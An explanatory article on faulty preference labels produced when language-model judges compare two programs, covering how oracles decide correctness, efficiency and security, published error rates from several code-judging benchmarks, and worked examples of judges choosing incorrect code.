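# Faulty preferences in AI-labelled code comparisons

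## What is an AI-labelled code comparison, and when is its label wrong?

An AI-labelled code comparison records which of two programs for the same task a language model picked as better. The model is called the judge, and its pick is called a preference label. AI developers collect these labels in large numbers to train models that write code. Sometimes the judge is asked which program is correct, faster or more secure, and picks the wrong one. The resulting label is called a faulty preference, and it is used in training like any other label.

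Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, reproduce a record short enough to check by hand.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Count the even digits and the odd digits of an integer. For −12 the answer is (1, 1). |
| Program A | Turns the number into text and goes through it character by character, adding to the even count for 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 and to the odd count for 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. |
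| Program B | Drops the sign, then keeps removing the last digit and counting it for as long as the remaining number is greater than zero. |
| Criterion | Correctness |
| Judge's reason | Program A skips the minus sign, which is right "but might be unexpected"; Program B is "slightly more robust". |
| Preference label | B over A |

Program B gives the wrong answer for zero. Its loop runs only while the number is greater than zero, so for 0 it never starts, and the function reports no digits when it should report one even digit. Program A reads the character "0" and counts it.

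The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. A second 2024 judge, DeepSeek V2.5, also chose B, claiming that A mishandles negative numbers because it never takes the absolute value. A actually handles them correctly, because the minus sign is in neither of its lists of digits and is skipped. Three software developers each spent five to seven minutes on the pair, and all three called it a tie. Running both programs on the input 0 would have settled the comparison immediately.

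What makes the preference faulty is the choice alone. Had Claude picked A for the same muddled reason, the label would have been right.

The criterion is the property that the judge has to compare, and the prompt must state it so that people can check the label afterwards. Liu and colleagues used a template that contains the instruction, both programs and the criterion, and their judges had to give brief feedback followed by a set sentence naming the winner. Other prompts are vaguer, such as one in *Codifying the Judge* (2026) that has the judge choose which of two responses better serves the user's needs and answer "A" or "B" with a justification. A label from such a prompt is harder to call wrong because no single property decides it.

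### Why developers ask a model

Running both programs, the obvious alternative to asking an AI which is better, is often impractical. As Liu and colleagues point out, a program may need particular hardware or exact versions of other software, which are hard to work out from the code itself. It may also be a fragment that does not run at all. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) add in *Themis* that code without outside dependencies is very rare in practice, so a developer who trains only on self-contained, runnable programs trains on an unrepresentative sample.

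How much this matters depends on the task. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than fifty papers on reinforcement learning for software work, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Running tests takes few resources when the model writes a single function from a description. It takes many more when the model has to repair a fault in a large repository, and it is often impractical for code completion, where the output is a piece of an unfinished program. Execution was still the dominant source of reward in those papers, though rewards based on learned preferences were growing fastest. So published work on training code generators does not rely mainly on AI judges, whose labels matter where tests are missing or take too many resources to run.

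The other alternative is to use human experts, who are slow. Liu and colleagues had 18 developers label code pairs, with three developers per pair. Each developer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, so one label required more than 23 minutes of labour. That labour costs about $6 at California's minimum wage, and experienced programmers surely charge more. A large open model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, labelled the same material for roughly a hundredth of that cost. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) also reports that developers prefer criticising one answer to comparing two, so the project trained a judge on their criticisms and used it to produce the comparisons.

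### From label to trained model

Preference labels are commonly used to train a reward model, a second model that learns to reproduce the labels on programs that no judge has seen. Many reward models read one program at a time and return a number. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these models, whose scores cannot depend on the order of the two programs, from judges, which name a winner. Other reward models, including the ones Liu and colleagues trained, read both programs and answer "A" or "B". The code generator then writes programs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring programs.

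*BigCodeArena* (2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human evaluation. When an AI judge supplies the labels, the reward model is a proxy for the judge, which is itself a proxy for human evaluation.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the generator further. They sample several programs for one task and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which is called best-of-n selection. A judge can take the reward model's place. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment in which a judge re-ranked ten candidate programs for problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks.

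Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Each step makes the chosen program more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the generator from before this training. The training uses the two programs and the choice between them, but not the judge's written reason. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places this stage after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good code. The paper also describes Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a related method that needs no pairs and uses a "good" or "bad" label on each program instead. For either method, the labels can come from running tests or from a judge without changing the training procedure.

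Filtering, in which a judge decides which examples enter the training set, is less visible. Liu and colleagues took 22,469 commits (recorded changes to existing code) and had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explain each change and judge whether it clearly improved the program. If so, the model rewrote the commit as a training pair with the later version as the preferred version. It discarded about 8 per cent of the commits.

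One of the discarded changes wrapped an import in an error handler so that the program would keep running when an optional package was missing. The model classified this change as minor. Another reader might have kept it, but a discarded example has no label to dispute. The kept examples can be labelled wrongly, because the later version of a program is usually, but not always, the better one.

### What fixes the right answer

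Calling a label wrong requires an oracle, which is a check outside the judge that determines which program is better on the stated criterion. Liu and colleagues built CodePrefBench, a benchmark for judges, using a different oracle for each of three criteria.

A program is correct if it gives the required result for every input it is supposed to accept. The usual check is test execution, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with known answers. In the correctness pairs of Liu and colleagues, one program is a human-written reference solution and the other is a model's attempt that failed a test. Failing a sound test proves that a program is incorrect, but passing is weaker evidence of correctness because nobody can try every input. If the test suite for the digit-counting task had left out zero, Program B might well have passed.

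Whole-program tests clearly miss some mistakes in individual functions. Nechnech and colleagues divided programs into separate functions and tested each function as well as the whole. Their three training sets each contained between 1,194 and 1,428 conflicts in which a program passed its own tests while a function inside it failed. Some of these are probably not bugs that a user would ever meet, because a language model wrote the function-level tests, and a function may fail on an input that the rest of the program never sends it.

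Test suites can also miss a program that doesn't handle invalid inputs as specified, according to Paul and colleagues, because they normally supply well-formed ones. For example, if a square-root function must raise an error for negative numbers, a suite that tests only positive numbers will pass a version that never raises it. Tests written by a language model can also be wrong.

A program is more efficient than another if it does the same job with less running time or less memory. The direct way to compare speed is to time both programs, but timings are noisy unless the programs run in a tightly controlled environment, because other work on the same machine slows them unpredictably. Liu and colleagues instead counted processor instructions, using inputs large or awkward enough to expose slow programs. They also paired solutions that were several places apart in the speed ranking, so that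 the difference would be clear.

Instruction counts vary less between runs than measured running times, but they leave out the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory, which can be much of the total. Both measures also hold only for the inputs tested. Insertion sort, a simple sorting method, is very fast on a list that is almost in order and very slow on a long shuffled one. Which of two sorting programs is more efficient can therefore depend on the test list, and a label that contradicts one measurement might agree with another.

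A program is secure to the extent that attackers cannot use it to read, change or run things its owner did not intend. Ordinary test suites do not cover this, and Masud and colleagues note that reliable execution signals for vulnerabilities are often weak or missing. The common oracle is static analysis, in which a tool reads the source code without running it and flags patterns that experts have listed as dangerous. Liu and colleagues began with 351 Python vulnerabilities that such tools had flagged, had GPT-4o repair them, and ran the tools again to confirm each repair. This left 207 pairs, each with one flagged program and one clean one.

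In such a pair, "secure" means that the tool no longer reports a weakness. According to Paul and colleagues, static analysers rely broadly on surface patterns and miss weaknesses that depend on other packages or on what happens when the program runs. For instance, the safety of opening a file can depend on who supplies its name, which the function that opens it may not show. A clean scan also doesn't show that the repaired program still does its job.

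### Ties, taste and badly posed questions

A faulty preference is a label that contradicts a sound oracle on the stated criterion. Many labels that look doubtful are not faulty by this definition.

Some pairs are ties, such as two correct programs compared on correctness. A judge that has to name a winner will still name one. Its label carries no information about correctness, but it doesn't contradict anything. Liu and colleagues therefore left ties out of their benchmark and kept only pairs with a clear better and worse program. The oracle also determines whether a pair is a tie, so the three developers who saw no difference between the digit-counting programs were mistaken.

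Labels based on taste are harder to check because there is no oracle to check them against. One programmer likes short code and another likes code that spells everything out. For a separate part of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 309 programming tasks, picked the two that differed most in their text, and asked three developers which one they would use. They kept 145 pairs on which the developers' preferences did not conflict. They concede that even in these pairs, the human choice is sometimes only one of several reasonable ones. A judge that chooses differently has disagreed with some developers, but it has not made a factual error. This defence does not apply when a judge is asked which program is correct and chooses the more readable one, because that question has a right answer that does not depend on readability.

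Some questions also have no satisfactory answer. Liu and colleagues found one in CyberSecEval, the security benchmark from which they took their vulnerable programs. It concerns hashing, which computes a short fingerprint from a file. A hash function is suitable for security only if nobody can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. Researchers have found ways to do this for SHA-1, an older function, and experts advise against using it wherever an attacker might be involved. SHA-256 is the usual replacement.

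The instruction was to write a Python function that calculates the SHA-1 hash of a file. Program A used SHA-256 and Program B used SHA-1. The criterion was security. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose A because SHA-1 is broken. DeepSeek V2.5 agreed that SHA-256 is stronger but chose B, noting that the instruction specified SHA-1. The oracle marks A as correct, so a mechanical count would record DeepSeek's label as a security error.

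Blaming the judge would be unfair, because the fault was in how the item was made. CyberSecEval's instruction had been a description of the insecure program, so the repaired version seemed not to follow it. The judge's prompt asked which program better met the criterion "while following" the instruction, and here no program could do both. The request was not necessarily foolish either, since a function that returns SHA-256 is useless to someone who has to compare a file with an existing list of SHA-1 fingerprints.

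Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write neutral instructions for their security pairs. The new instruction for this pair asks for "the hash" of the file without naming a function, so the security question has an answer again. Most of the judges they tested chose the program that uses SHA-256. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to pick a winner. It called both programs vulnerable to timing attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from how long a computation takes, and didn't mention the choice of hash function. Liu and colleagues give half a point for an answer that names no winner, the same as the average score from a coin toss. The three developers called the pair a tie under both wordings.

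Rewording the instruction makes the count of errors fairer, but it doesn't fix a training set that already contains the original item. Training on the label "B over A" still rewards a program for using SHA-1, even if the judge had a sensible reason for choosing B.

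## How often do AI judges choose the worse program?

In published tests, AI judges have chosen the worse program in anywhere from under 1 per cent to about half of comparisons, depending on the judge, the criterion and the programs. On correctness, even strong judges have chosen the incorrect program in roughly one pair in six.

### CodePrefBench and its human baseline

The digit-counting and SHA-1 pairs come from CodePrefBench, the benchmark in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. It has 1,364 pairs, of which 660 test correctness, 352 efficiency, 207 security and 145 developers' taste. The judges date from 2024 and companies have since replaced most of them, so the scores are out of date. They are still worth studying because Liu and colleagues also had people judge the same pairs.

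The correctness tasks come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python exercises with unusually thorough tests, and each task supplied at most two pairs. The efficiency pairs come from 121 tasks. Liu and colleagues balanced the order of the programs and removed the comments from all pairs that had an oracle. The human baseline is the majority vote of three developers per pair. Nearly all the developers had more than two years of programming experience, though judging by their results, few were security specialists.

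Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct was the best model on correctness, with 68.9 per cent against 84.9 per cent for the developers. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored between 48.5 and 52.4 per cent, where guessing would score 50. With 660 pairs, chance alone can move a score almost four points either way, so these four results cannot be told apart from guessing. The same four models scored between 67 and 75 per cent on efficiency, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

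The models did better than the developers on the other two criteria. Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, scored highest on both, with 81.2 per cent on efficiency (against the developers' 74.9) and 99.5 per cent on security (against 59.7). It also agreed with the developers most often on the preference pairs, at 71.7 per cent. Thirteen judges in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* also fell short of human agreement on such preferences.

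The security score for developers looks dreadful, since guessing would have earned them almost as much. They were not guessing, however.

### What the half points hide

CodePrefBench gives half a point for naming no winner, so a judge that calls every pair a tie scores 50 per cent without producing any faulty preferences. Guessing gives the same score, but half of the resulting labels are wrong.

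Liu and colleagues printed the half points for ties next to each score, which is enough to work out how often each judge chose the worse program. The developers' 59.7 per cent on security includes 37.0 points from ties. They therefore called 74 per cent of the pairs ties, chose the secure program in 22.7 per cent, and chose the vulnerable one in about 3 per cent. The last three columns below come from the same calculation. All figures are percentages.

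| Criterion | Who chose | Score | Better program | No winner | Worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Three developers | 84.9 | 75.5 | 18.8 | 5.7 |
| Correctness | Llama-3.1-405B | 68.9 | 66.2 | 5.4 | 28.4 |
| Correctness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8 | 65.0 | 1.6 | 33.4 |
| Efficiency | Three developers | 74.9 | 69.6 | 10.6 | 19.8 |
| Efficiency | Mistral Large 2 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 0.6 | 18.5 |
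| Security | Three developers | 59.7 | 22.7 | 74.0 | 3.3 |
| Security | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3 | 44.0 | 54.6 | 1.4 |
| Security | Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 5.4 | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| Security | Mistral Large 2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

(In their text, Liu and colleagues give 47.3 per cent as Gemma's share of undecided security pairs. That seems to be the half-point credit rather than the share, because the developers' credit is also half of their stated share of ties.)

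On correctness, the scores understate the gap between people and models. Llama chose the incorrect program about five times as often as the developers did. On efficiency, the developers and the best model chose the slower program almost equally often, and most of the difference in their scores comes from pairs on which the developers named no winner. On security, the developers mostly failed to see a difference, even though they rated their confidence as high or very high throughout. Missing a vulnerability is a failure in code review, but a tie does much less damage to a training set than a wrong label, because whoever trains the model can discard it.

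The human baseline also measures more than code reading. The developers' notes mention that one can check correctness by manual testing, while the judges had only the text of the two programs.

### Who wrote the programs

CodePrefBench's correctness and security scores may be skewed by who wrote the programs. Humans wrote the correct programs and models wrote the incorrect ones, while the secure programs were GPT-4o's repairs. A judge that tends to choose model-written code would lose points on correctness and gain them on security, and the models did score lowest on correctness and highest on security. Language models wrote both programs in the efficiency pairs, where the best models' scores fall in between.

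That pattern is suggestive, but it has an easier explanation. Many vulnerabilities are visible in a single line, such as a call to a function that executes arbitrary text, whereas a judge can often find a logical mistake only by following the program through an awkward input. The small models also count against a strong authorship effect. A model that knew nothing about correctness and was drawn to model-written code would score well below 50 per cent on the correctness pairs, and none of the four did. (A little skill and a little bias could of course cancel out.)

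Some judges may have seen the correct programs during training, which could push their correctness scores the other way. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found many close matches to the HumanEval and MBPP reference solutions in the Stack, a large public collection of code used for training. Nobody has measured the size of either effect in CodePrefBench, so Llama's score of 68.9 per cent could understate or overstate how well it judges correctness.

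### Harder pairs and thinking models

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, avoided the authorship problem by taking both programs from language models and grouping the pairs by the model that wrote them. They began with 1,055 competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and built 5,352 pairs for three tasks:

- In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge picks the program that solves the problem.
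- In code repair (2,409 pairs), the judge sees a failing program with its error message and picks the attempted fix that works.
- In unit test generation (840 pairs), the judge picks the test whose expected output is right.

For the first two tasks, Jiang and colleagues determined which answer was correct by running tests. For the third, they compared the expected outputs with known answers. They usually told the judge to write its own solution first and did not let it declare a tie. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged its scores.

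| Judge | Thinking model | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.2 | 57.9 | 53.3 |

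Because there are no ties, the rate of faulty preferences is 100 per cent minus the judge's accuracy. In code generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 26 judges, chose the worse program 18 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 42 per cent of the time.

A thinking model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in which it can check its steps and start again. In code generation, every thinking model scored between 64 and 82 per cent, and every other model between 53 and 60. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, beat Self-Taught-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and was trained specifically as a judge. However, the thinking models are mostly newer and also differ in their training, and Jiang and colleagues did not test the same model with thinking switched on and off. The size of the gain from thinking itself is therefore uncertain, although I would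 be surprised if it were small.

Extra training as a judge did little for reasoning models. The two RM-R1 judges started from DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. On code generation, one scored 1.3 points higher than its starting model and the other 1.3 points lower.

Judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the programs. In a comparison of twelve judges on code generation, average accuracy was 79.5 per cent on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1 per cent on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably because each pair needs one correct and one incorrect program for the same problem, and the problems that a stronger model sometimes fails are harder, with subtler mistakes. If so, judges will make more errors as code generators improve, unless the judges improve too.

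Choosing among several programs is even harder. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and gave credit only when the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 82 per cent of cases when judging Claude's programs but in only 42 per cent when judging its own.

Judges also seem to share some errors. Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by how many of the top judges got them right, so those judges' low scores on the hard pairs are partly a result of the sorting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked far below the top judges and probably wasn't used in the sorting, yet it chose correctly in only 43.9 per cent of the hard code generation pairs. If its mistakes were independent of the other judges' mistakes, it would have scored 50 per cent or above. Gemini 2.0 Flash and several other weak judges did about as badly, which suggests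 that something in these pairs leads different models to choose the wrong program.

### Order and the form of the question

Swapping the order of the two programs changed the accuracy of some judges by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B did better in all three tasks when the correct program came second. Qwen3-32B favoured the first program in code generation and the second in code repair, so no single correction would work for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed the least with order. The scores in the table hide this effect because they average over both orders, but it would still affect the labels of a developer who collects each one only once. The later conference version, *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), adds that variable names and misleading comments can also affect a judge's decisions.

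Jiang and colleagues also had ten judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, and counted the higher-scoring program as the judge's choice. Roughly half of the pairs tied. They conclude that direct comparison works better, which is true if every pair needs a label. But QwQ-32B chose the wrong program in only 7 per cent of pairs with separate scores, compared with 23 per cent when it compared the programs directly. With separate scores, it chose the right program in 46 per cent of pairs and tied in 47 per cent. When the scores differed, it chose correctly 86 per cent of the time.

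Those were probably the easier pairs, and the advantage did not hold for every judge. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was wrong more often than right when it scored programs separately. With some judges, though, a developer could get a smaller but cleaner training set by scoring programs one at a time and discarding ties.

### Accepting or rejecting one item

In other studies, the judge accepts or rejects a single item, so it can err by accepting something bad or by rejecting something good. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found mostly the first error in *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore. They collected 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, had 14 models write feedback on them, and then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours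 for the five that were new to the dataset.

Most judges correctly identified over 96 per cent of the good feedback but less than 25 per cent of the bad. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which correctly identified 53.5 per cent of the bad feedback but only 83.8 per cent of the good. A majority vote of all 14 judges didn't help, correctly identifying just 19.2 per cent of the bad feedback.

Overall accuracy almost completely hides the problem because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was bad. A judge that recognised 96 per cent of the good items and caught 25 per cent of the bad ones would agree with the experts about 91 per cent of the time. A judge that approved everything would agree slightly more often, at 92.5 per cent.

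These judges assessed feedback rather than code. They had to work out what the student intended, whether the diagnosis was right and whether the suggested fix would work, so the 25 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often a judge would accept a faulty program. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) provides some evidence of the same leniency towards code, describing an earlier study in which smaller or open models often classified incorrect programs as correct.

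Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models frequently rejected correct programs. They took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whether the code met the requirement. The models rejected correct programs more often when the prompt also required an explanation and a corrected version, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that the code is wrong.

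Neither failure translates directly into faulty preferences. Suppose that a judge accepts a share *a* of good programs and rejects a share *b* of bad ones, and that its two verdicts on a pair are independent. It then prefers the good program with probability *ab* and the bad one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the remaining pairs are ties. With *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.25, it would get 24 per cent of pairs right, 3 per cent wrong and 73 per cent tied. A hopelessly lenient judge can thus produce very few faulty preferences, provided that nobody forces it to break the ties. (Real verdicts on two answers to the same problem are unlikely to be independent, so the exact numbers would differ.)

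The most recent models with published results also judged programs one at a time. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 900 C++ programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest. One third of the programs were correct according to the official tests, so a judge that rejected every program would have scored 67 per cent. Both models scored about 95 per cent on the easier divisions. On the harder ones, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 90.8 per cent.

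Deng and colleagues also used 1,046 programs with well-hidden faults. Each had passed the standard tests for its problem before another user found an input that broke it. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 24 per cent of these programs and GPT-5.5 accepted 10 per cent. Both models were far less lenient than the judges in the Singapore study, but every program in this set was faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

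There seems to be no published test in which these two models, or any newer ones, choose between two programs. The pairwise figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet are from 2025, and current judges may well do better on the same pairs.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

A single error rate combining all these results would mean very little, because the same score means different things on different tests. A score of 67 per cent is well above chance when the judge has to choose between two programs. It is worthless on the Olympiad set, where rejecting everything scores the same, and on the Singapore feedback it would be much worse than approving everything. CodeJudge-Eval, an older benchmark that Deng and colleagues cite, covers categories of fault as well as correctness, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

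The choice of pairs affects the error rate as much as the form of the question does. Jiang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost perfect on JudgeBench, an earlier benchmark with weaker models' answers, but wrong on 18 per cent of the code generation pairs in their own benchmark. An average of the two results would mainly reflect how many pairs each benchmark contains.

Even an average within one benchmark can mislead. Llama-3.1-405B chose the incorrect program in 28 per cent of the correctness pairs, compared with 6 per cent for the developers. But when Liu and colleagues averaged the scores for correctness, efficiency and security, Llama scored 82.2 per cent and the developers 73.2 per cent. Llama's average was higher largely because the developers called many security pairs ties.

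Benchmarks also leave out pairs in which both programs are correct or both are incorrect, which training sets include. If such pairs made up half of a training set, a judge that errs on 18 per cent of the other pairs would put faulty preferences on 9 per cent of the whole set, and another 50 per cent of the labels would carry no information about correctness. Few developers know these proportions for their own data. To estimate them, they would have to run an oracle on a random sample of the pairs their judge has labelled.

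## Why do judges prefer incorrect code?

In the published cases, a judge that preferred the incorrect program usually objected to something harmless in the correct program and overlooked the real fault in the incorrect one. Running the two programs would have exposed both mistakes. These mistakes may not have caused the choice, because a judge can also write a bad argument for a choice it would have made anyway.

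### The shortest palindrome

In the clearest case in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, the task is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. A palindrome reads the same in both directions, so the answer for "cata" is "catac".

One method is to find the longest palindrome at the end of the string and then add a mirror image of whatever comes before it. For example, "cata" ends in "ata", which leaves only the "c" to mirror. Both programs in the pair use this method and differ only in the line that sets the order in which they try the possible endings. The short function below reproduces that difference, but it is neither of the two programs.

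```python
def complete(text, starts):
    for i in starts:
        ending = text[i:]
        if ending == ending[::-1]:         # is this ending a palindrome?
            return text + text[:i][::-1]   # mirror what comes before it

complete("cata", [0, 1, 2, 3])   # Program A's order: returns "catac"
complete("cata", [3, 2, 1])      # Program B's order: returns "catatac"
```

Program A tries the longest ending first. It rejects "cata", accepts "ata" and returns "catac". Program B starts with the shortest ending, "a". A single letter is always a palindrome, so B's loop stops at its first step whatever the input. Here, B mirrors the other three letters and returns "catatac", a palindrome that begins with "cata" but is two letters too long.

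Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 both chose B. Claude correctly identified the goal, finding the longest palindrome at the end, and the direction in which each program searches. But it got the consequence backwards, claiming that A "may not always find the longest palindromic suffix" and that B would. The task included "cata" and its answer as an example, and tracing B on it for one step would have refuted this claim.

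DeepSeek flagged "incorrect slicing and potential index errors" in A when *i* is 0. The ending starts at position *i*, so when *i* is 0 the ending is the whole string. To mirror the part before the ending, A reads backwards from position *i* − 1. When *i* is 0, that is position −1, which in Python means the last character. Python would not report an error but would copy the whole string backwards, turning "aba" into "abaaba".

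That wrong answer cannot occur, because A reaches the line with *i* at 0 only if the whole string is a palindrome, and A's first line has already returned every such string unchanged. The line does look suspicious on its own, though, and B's loop stops before *i* gets to 0, so a reader who worried about that line would naturally lean towards B.

Three developers also compared the programs. They took 6, 7 and 20 minutes, and all three chose A.

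### Zero and lower-case letters

In the digit-counting pair, both judges wrote about the minus sign in the task's example, −12, but neither mentioned zero, the only input on which Program B fails. Program B also looks careful because it explicitly takes the absolute value of the number.

According to Liu and colleagues, judges that make such errors generally focus on a fragment of the program or on one edge case and overlook other lines that affect it. DeepSeek's errors fit this description well. It missed the opening line that protects the palindrome program, and it overlooked A's lists of digits when it objected about negative numbers. Claude's palindrome error fits less well, because Claude discussed the whole search but got its effect backwards. Liu and colleagues chose these cases because they are easy to understand, so the cases don't show how common each kind of error is.

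In a third case, the judges were right to disagree with the developers. The program has to split a string at its spaces, or at its commas if there are no spaces. If there are neither, it has to count the lower-case letters in odd positions in the alphabet, where *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. For "Bd" the count is 1, because the B is a capital.

All three developers chose the incorrect program after six to eight minutes, and two of them were "very confident". According to Liu and colleagues, they had missed the word "lower-case". The project page suggests that they liked the incorrect program for its simplicity. Claude and DeepSeek both chose the correct one. (The detail is easy to get wrong. Liu and colleagues themselves summarise the task as counting letters with odd ASCII values, the numbers that computers use to store characters. The ASCII value of *a* is 97, so the letters in odd positions are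 the ones with even values.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that people tend to miss details, whereas models struggle with the program as a whole. That is plausible for the palindrome and lower-case pairs, but it does not explain the digit-counting pair, where people and models missed the same detail.

### Plausible near-misses

The incorrect palindrome program, B, is right surprisingly often. For example, the only palindrome at the end of "cat" is "t", and both programs return "catac", so a judge that tried B on this input would have found nothing wrong.

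Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied programs of this kind in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. They call an incorrect program a counterfeit if a model produces it in ordinary sampling and it passes some weak check. For HumanEval tasks, the program had to pass at least 10 per cent of a thorough set of tests. For problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews, it had to finish in time without crashing and give a wrong answer.

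Gu and colleagues showed models equal numbers of correct and counterfeit programs and asked whether each one did what its description required. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did much better on the correct programs than on the counterfeits because they tended to accept both. GPT-4 was right about 80 per cent of the time and did not have this tendency.

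Developers have long since replaced these models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. A second experiment is more useful because it suggests how a judge comes to accept a near-miss. Gu and colleagues gave the models a program and an input, without the task description, and asked what the program would return. On inputs where a counterfeit returns a wrong result, the models often predicted the result of a correct program, in some sets more often than they predicted the counterfeit's real output. They had apparently recognised what the program was meant to do and predicted that behaviour. GPT-4 also made this mistake, but less often.

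GPT-3.5 can approve incorrect code even when it has the knowledge needed to reject it. In one example, a program had to decide whether every opening bracket in a string has a corresponding closing bracket, but it only compared the number of each kind. It therefore accepts "><", in which the closing bracket comes first. GPT-3.5 approved the program, yet when Gu and colleagues asked it to write the function itself, it took into account that the closing bracket has to come second.

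This gap between writing and checking was general. Models were hardly any better at spotting counterfeits for problems they could solve easily than for problems they usually failed. Counterfeits from stronger models were also no harder to spot than those from weaker ones. This last result seems to conflict with the findings of Jiang and colleagues, whose judges did far worse on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro than on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the models that wrote the counterfeits had 7 to 34 billion parameters and were all weak by current standards, so their range of ability may have been too narrow to reveal a difference.

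### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen found that judges erred in the opposite direction. Their tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small collection of classic algorithms with known bugs. They used three prompts to ask judges whether the program met the requirement. The shortest required only a yes or no, and the second also required an explanation. The longest required a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

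The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each judge rejected.

| Judge | HumanEval: verdict only | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
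| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |

Most of the judges rarely accepted buggy programs from these two sets. GPT-4o accepted 2.4 per cent of the buggy HumanEval programs under the shortest prompt and none under the longest, but it also rejected more correct HumanEval programs under the longest prompt, 120 compared with 43.

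Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs when it had to give one. Asking for a fix as well raised every judge's rejection rate above its rate under the shortest prompt, but the increase may be noise for some judges. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt, as the baseline for a later experiment. In that set, Claude rejected 46.0 per cent of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36.0, and Gemini rejected 25.0 per cent instead of 34.1. Gemini's second figure is slightly below its rate for the shortest prompt. GPT-4o's increase is far too large to be noise.

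The wording of the longest prompt probably matters more than its length. Two of its three steps apply only if the answer is no, so a judge that answers yes has almost nothing left to do. Because the judge must answer before it explains, its written explanation cannot have caused it to reject the program, but expecting to have to find and repair a fault may well have.

Jin and Chen classified the reasons given in 4,190 rejections of correct programs. In nearly half, the judge claimed a logic error, often without naming any input on which the program would fail. In 14 per cent, the judge relied on a requirement that was not in the task. In 13 per cent, it claimed a boundary mistake, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and in 12 per cent it misread the task. Complaints about speed or style were rare, so most of the rejections were based on defects that the programs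 did not have.

Some of these rejections may be more reasonable than they appear. MBPP often describes a task in a single sentence, which can be read in several ways, and the reference program follows only one of them. Jin and Chen acknowledge this problem. Vague descriptions could also be why three of the five judges rejected correct MBPP programs much more often than correct HumanEval programs, even when they only had to answer yes or no.

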